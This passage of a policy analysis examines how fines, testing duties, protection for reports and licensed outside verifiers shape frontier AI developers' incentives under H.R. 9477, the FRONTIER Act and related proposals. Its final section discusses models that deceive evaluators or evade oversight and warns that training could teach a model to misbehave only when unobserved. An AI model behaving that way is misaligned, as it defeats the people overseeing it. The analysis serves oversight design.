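Polinsky and Shavell note that if a government could perfectly control what firms test, it should require disclosure, because the duty to disclose could no longer discourage testing. Requiring developers to run set tests on a schedule gives a government some of that control.

A duty to test is easier to enforce than a duty to report, because officials can see that a test result is missing on the day it is due but may never discover one that a developer hides. If they have a 10% chance of discovering a hidden result, the fine for hiding it must exceed $150 million before reporting becomes the cheaper choice. That is 75 days at H.R. 9477's maximum rate of $2 million a day. If officials are certain to notice a skipped test, a fine of just over $700,000 is enough to make testing the cheaper choice.

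Raising the fine for not reporting, without requiring tests, can discourage testing. With a fine of $20 million, the developer in the example expects to lose $2 million by hiding a bad result, so it would hide one, but it would pay up to $1.6 million for the test. With a fine above $150 million, it would report a bad result but pay only up to $300,000 for the test, so it would skip a test that costs more.

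Several proposals include a duty to test. In the policy framework behind its draft bill, Anthropic (2026) recommends that covered developers test their models for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattack, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the others. The draft bill keeps this duty, according to Baker Botts. Under the framework, penalties for skipping a required evaluation would rise with repeated violations and with the company's global revenue. H.R. 9477's flat maximum of $2 million is 0.4% of annual revenue for a company that earns $500 million but 0.004% for one that earns $50 billion.

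A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the government do the testing. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the bill would require developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to take part in an evaluation programme at the Department of Energy. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, and could not deploy a model without complying. Some of the tests would be classified, which should make them harder to prepare for.

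California's SB 53 relies more on companies. According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), developers design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. That works well only if the developers have chosen tests that could reveal risks.

The FRONTIER Act, also in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require large developers to comply with their own published frameworks, and an independent auditor would check every year whether they had. A company that promised quarterly biology tests and skipped one would be in breach. This also gives companies a reason to promise very little. The Under Secretary could prevent that by setting minimum requirements for frameworks, including which tests they must contain, as the bill would allow.

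A fixed list of required tests leaves gaps. Polinsky and Shavell give two examples. American bicycle makers must test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and need not test how long the cables last. Mattress makers must expose their products to a flame for 30 minutes, but need not check whether the smoke is toxic. A fixed list of AI tests would have similar gaps, and they would grow with each new model. A law could reduce the problem by also requiring a minimum amount of open-ended red-teaming and having developers list the tests they considered but did not run.

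### Other ways to avoid a report

A law that relies on a company's own thresholds gives the company an incentive to raise one before its next model reaches it. Anthropic narrowed its threshold for automated research in July 2026, when its models were already close to it. This shows how easily a company can make such a change, but it is not evidence of an attempt to avoid a report, because no duty to report to the government depended on that threshold and the company published its reasons.

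The FRONTIER Act would require a large developer to publish a justification within 30 days after materially changing its framework. A company could therefore raise a threshold, test a model against the new level and release it before explaining the change. Applying the threshold in force when training began would close this gap.

Triggers based on test scores or measured uplift give developers a reason to elicit less from their models, because weaker results mean less to report. Two clauses in H.R. 9477 add to this incentive. The clause on automated research covers only what a model does "when unprompted", so a developer could avoid triggering it by not looking at what its model does without instructions. The clause on evading human control excludes behaviour that appeared only in an evaluation designed to elicit it and does not indicate what the model would do in deployment. A developer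 could label more of its testing as designed evaluation and decide for itself that the results do not indicate this.

The best way to check whether a developer's tests are missing capabilities is to repeat some of them independently. If government testers reran one in ten of a developer's evaluations and consistently got higher scores, they would know roughly how much the developer was missing. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary order an extra assessment for the largest developers at any time to reproduce or validate earlier findings.

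A reporting duty triggered by suspicion or reasonable belief rewards companies that put few of their doubts in writing. Polinsky and Shavell cite litigation over drugs, medical devices, cars and tobacco to show the legal threat firms face if they fail to disclose risks. One newspaper headline they cite refers to papers showing that the device maker Guidant had considered warning doctors of hazards. After reading that headline, a cautious lawyer could advise staff to discuss hazards by phone instead of in writing.

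The main remedies for missing records rely on people who know what was not written down. H.R. 9477 would let the Secretary take testimony under oath. Anthropic's framework would require anonymous internal reporting channels, protect employees and contractors who report in good faith, and ban contracts that stop them from doing so. The FRONTIER Act would let any member of the public, including employees, report a critical safety incident confidentially to the Under Secretary, but a dangerous capability found in a test would usually not qualify as one.

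Heavy fines for failing to report, combined with a low threshold of suspicion, encourage developers to report every result, much as banks over-report suspicious transactions. A developer might also do this deliberately to hide one alarming result among 200 dull ones. Officials could counter both by requiring a named executive to certify the estimated probability of danger for each result. An executive who certified 1% for a result that the company's own experts put at 40% would have to explain the difference.

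### Should governments be able to use a report against its author?

The third row of the table depends on making reports less risky for developers. H.R. 9477 tries to do this by barring governments and courts from using a report against the developer that filed it, except to respond to a danger or enforce the reporting duty. Anyone suing the developer would need independent evidence.

One objection to this protection is that it shields companies. A capability report may be the frankest account of what a company knew and when. If somebody later used the model to hurt people, the victims could not show that report to a court, and most of the independent evidence would be inside the company. But besides the report itself, the protection covers only material created for the "sole purpose" of preparing or submitting it, so a lawsuit could still draw on ordinary test logs and emails. As a result,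 employees would be safer writing their worries in a draft report than in an email.

Supporters of protection reply that without it, companies will send fewer reports and look less hard for anything to report. EPA's amnesty gives this some support, since companies handed over thousands of old studies once the agency capped the fines for reporting late. But the amnesty did not stop anyone from using the studies themselves against the companies. It shows that companies respond to legal penalties, but not that they need protection as broad as H.R. 9477's.

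The reply is much stronger for capabilities than for incidents. A developer that finds a dangerous ability in a contained test has usually harmed nobody, so protecting its report shields little wrongdoing. A developer that carelessly lost its model's weights may be seriously at fault, yet H.R. 9477 protects both reports equally. It also protects reports filed a year late, except from a penalty for lateness. Congress could limit the protection to capability reports that developers file on time and before anyone is hurt.

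The bar on using reports to "regulate" a developer could also make it harder to correct the thresholds for covered models. If the first few reports show that the Secretary has set the thresholds too high, lowering them would impose new duties on the companies that reported. The exception for preventing risks to public safety probably allows this, but a company could argue otherwise. One more sentence in the bill would settle the question.

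The FRONTIER Act's sections on reporting and outside verification do not bar the use of reports against the company. State attorneys general could choose to receive the incident reports and quarterly risk summaries, and could sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. A report could also contribute to an emergency order suspending a model. A company with a borderline result would therefore have more to lose by reporting it than under H.R. 9477. Anthropic's framework falls between the two bills. It would keep incident reports out of public records, but it says compliance alone should not give a company immunity or a safe harbour under state law.

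### Giving the trigger to outside evaluators

Lawmakers can also change the incentive by giving the duty to somebody who does not lose sales by reporting. Section 5 of the FRONTIER Act does this for "very large" developers, those that have earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over 36 months. Each would have to hire a verification organisation licensed by the Under Secretary and give it unredacted access to records, staff and systems.

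The verifier's duties to report have three different speeds:

- It must submit an assessment at least every six months.
- It must submit a supplemental report within seven days of determining that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, for example because of "emergent model capabilities".
- It must refer a model to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours of determining that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk.

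The seven-day duty is the closest thing in the bill to a capability report. If a verifier had approved a developer's safeguards in March and the model was found in May to be able to attack power stations, the government could hear about it within a week, even if there had been no theft, loss of control or injury. The developer could not edit the report first, because the verifier must send it to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time. But if the existing safeguards were still good enough, the verifier would not have to file a supplemental report, however dangerous the ability. The government might then not hear about it until the next six-monthly assessment.

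Verifiers would also have reasons to be frank. The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix. Verifiers would be immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, except in cases of wilful misconduct. This would make them less likely to report trivial findings for fear of being sued, but it would also weaken one reason to search thoroughly.

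Anthropic's draft AEGIS Act also gives outside evaluators 72 hours to report, but only from when they finish their assessment, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). If an eight-week assessment begins on 1 March and the evaluator becomes convinced on 8 March that the danger is imminent, the FRONTIER Act would require a referral by 11 March, while the draft would allow the evaluator to wait until 29 April. Starting the 72 hours when the evaluator reaches that conclusion would prevent this delay without rushing the rest of the assessment.

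Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge before it could stop a model, so a mistaken report alone could not shut down a product. That should make evaluators more willing to report early, although it would also slow the response to a real emergency.

CNA reported that developers could pay their evaluators under the draft, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. This is a weak safeguard, because an evaluator that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient even if its fee is fixed. Anthropic calls this problem "evaluator shopping" in its framework and suggests that government agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, particularly in high-stakes cases, and that the industry pay through a common fund. Random assignment seems the most useful of these measures, because it prevents developers from rehiring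 evaluators for being lenient.

An independent evaluator can miss what a company does not show it. Anthropic is giving a team from METR "employee-like access", which should let evaluators see doubts that never reach a formal report. But SB 53 places its reporting duty on developers, so it does not require METR to report its findings to the state.

### When fewer reports are a bad sign

Penalties can also affect how developers train their models. H.R. 9477 would require reports of models that deceive their evaluators or try to evade human oversight. If every such report brought a fine, a stricter rule or bad publicity, a developer would want to file fewer. It could fix the cause of the behaviour, as the law intends, or it could train the model against the cases its tests had caught. In the second case, the model might learn to misbehave only when it would go unnoticed.

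Both responses would reduce the number of reports, and officials could not tell from the number alone which one had happened. Congress could weaken the second incentive by penalising only late, missing or dishonest reports, and never the behaviour described in them. H.R. 9477 mostly does this already by limiting how reports can be used. Developers could also state in follow-up reports what they changed in training after each finding. Outside evaluators could keep some of their tests secret from developers, so that nobody could train a model to pass them. A model that behaved well on the developer's tests but badly on the evaluators' would be an obvious warning.
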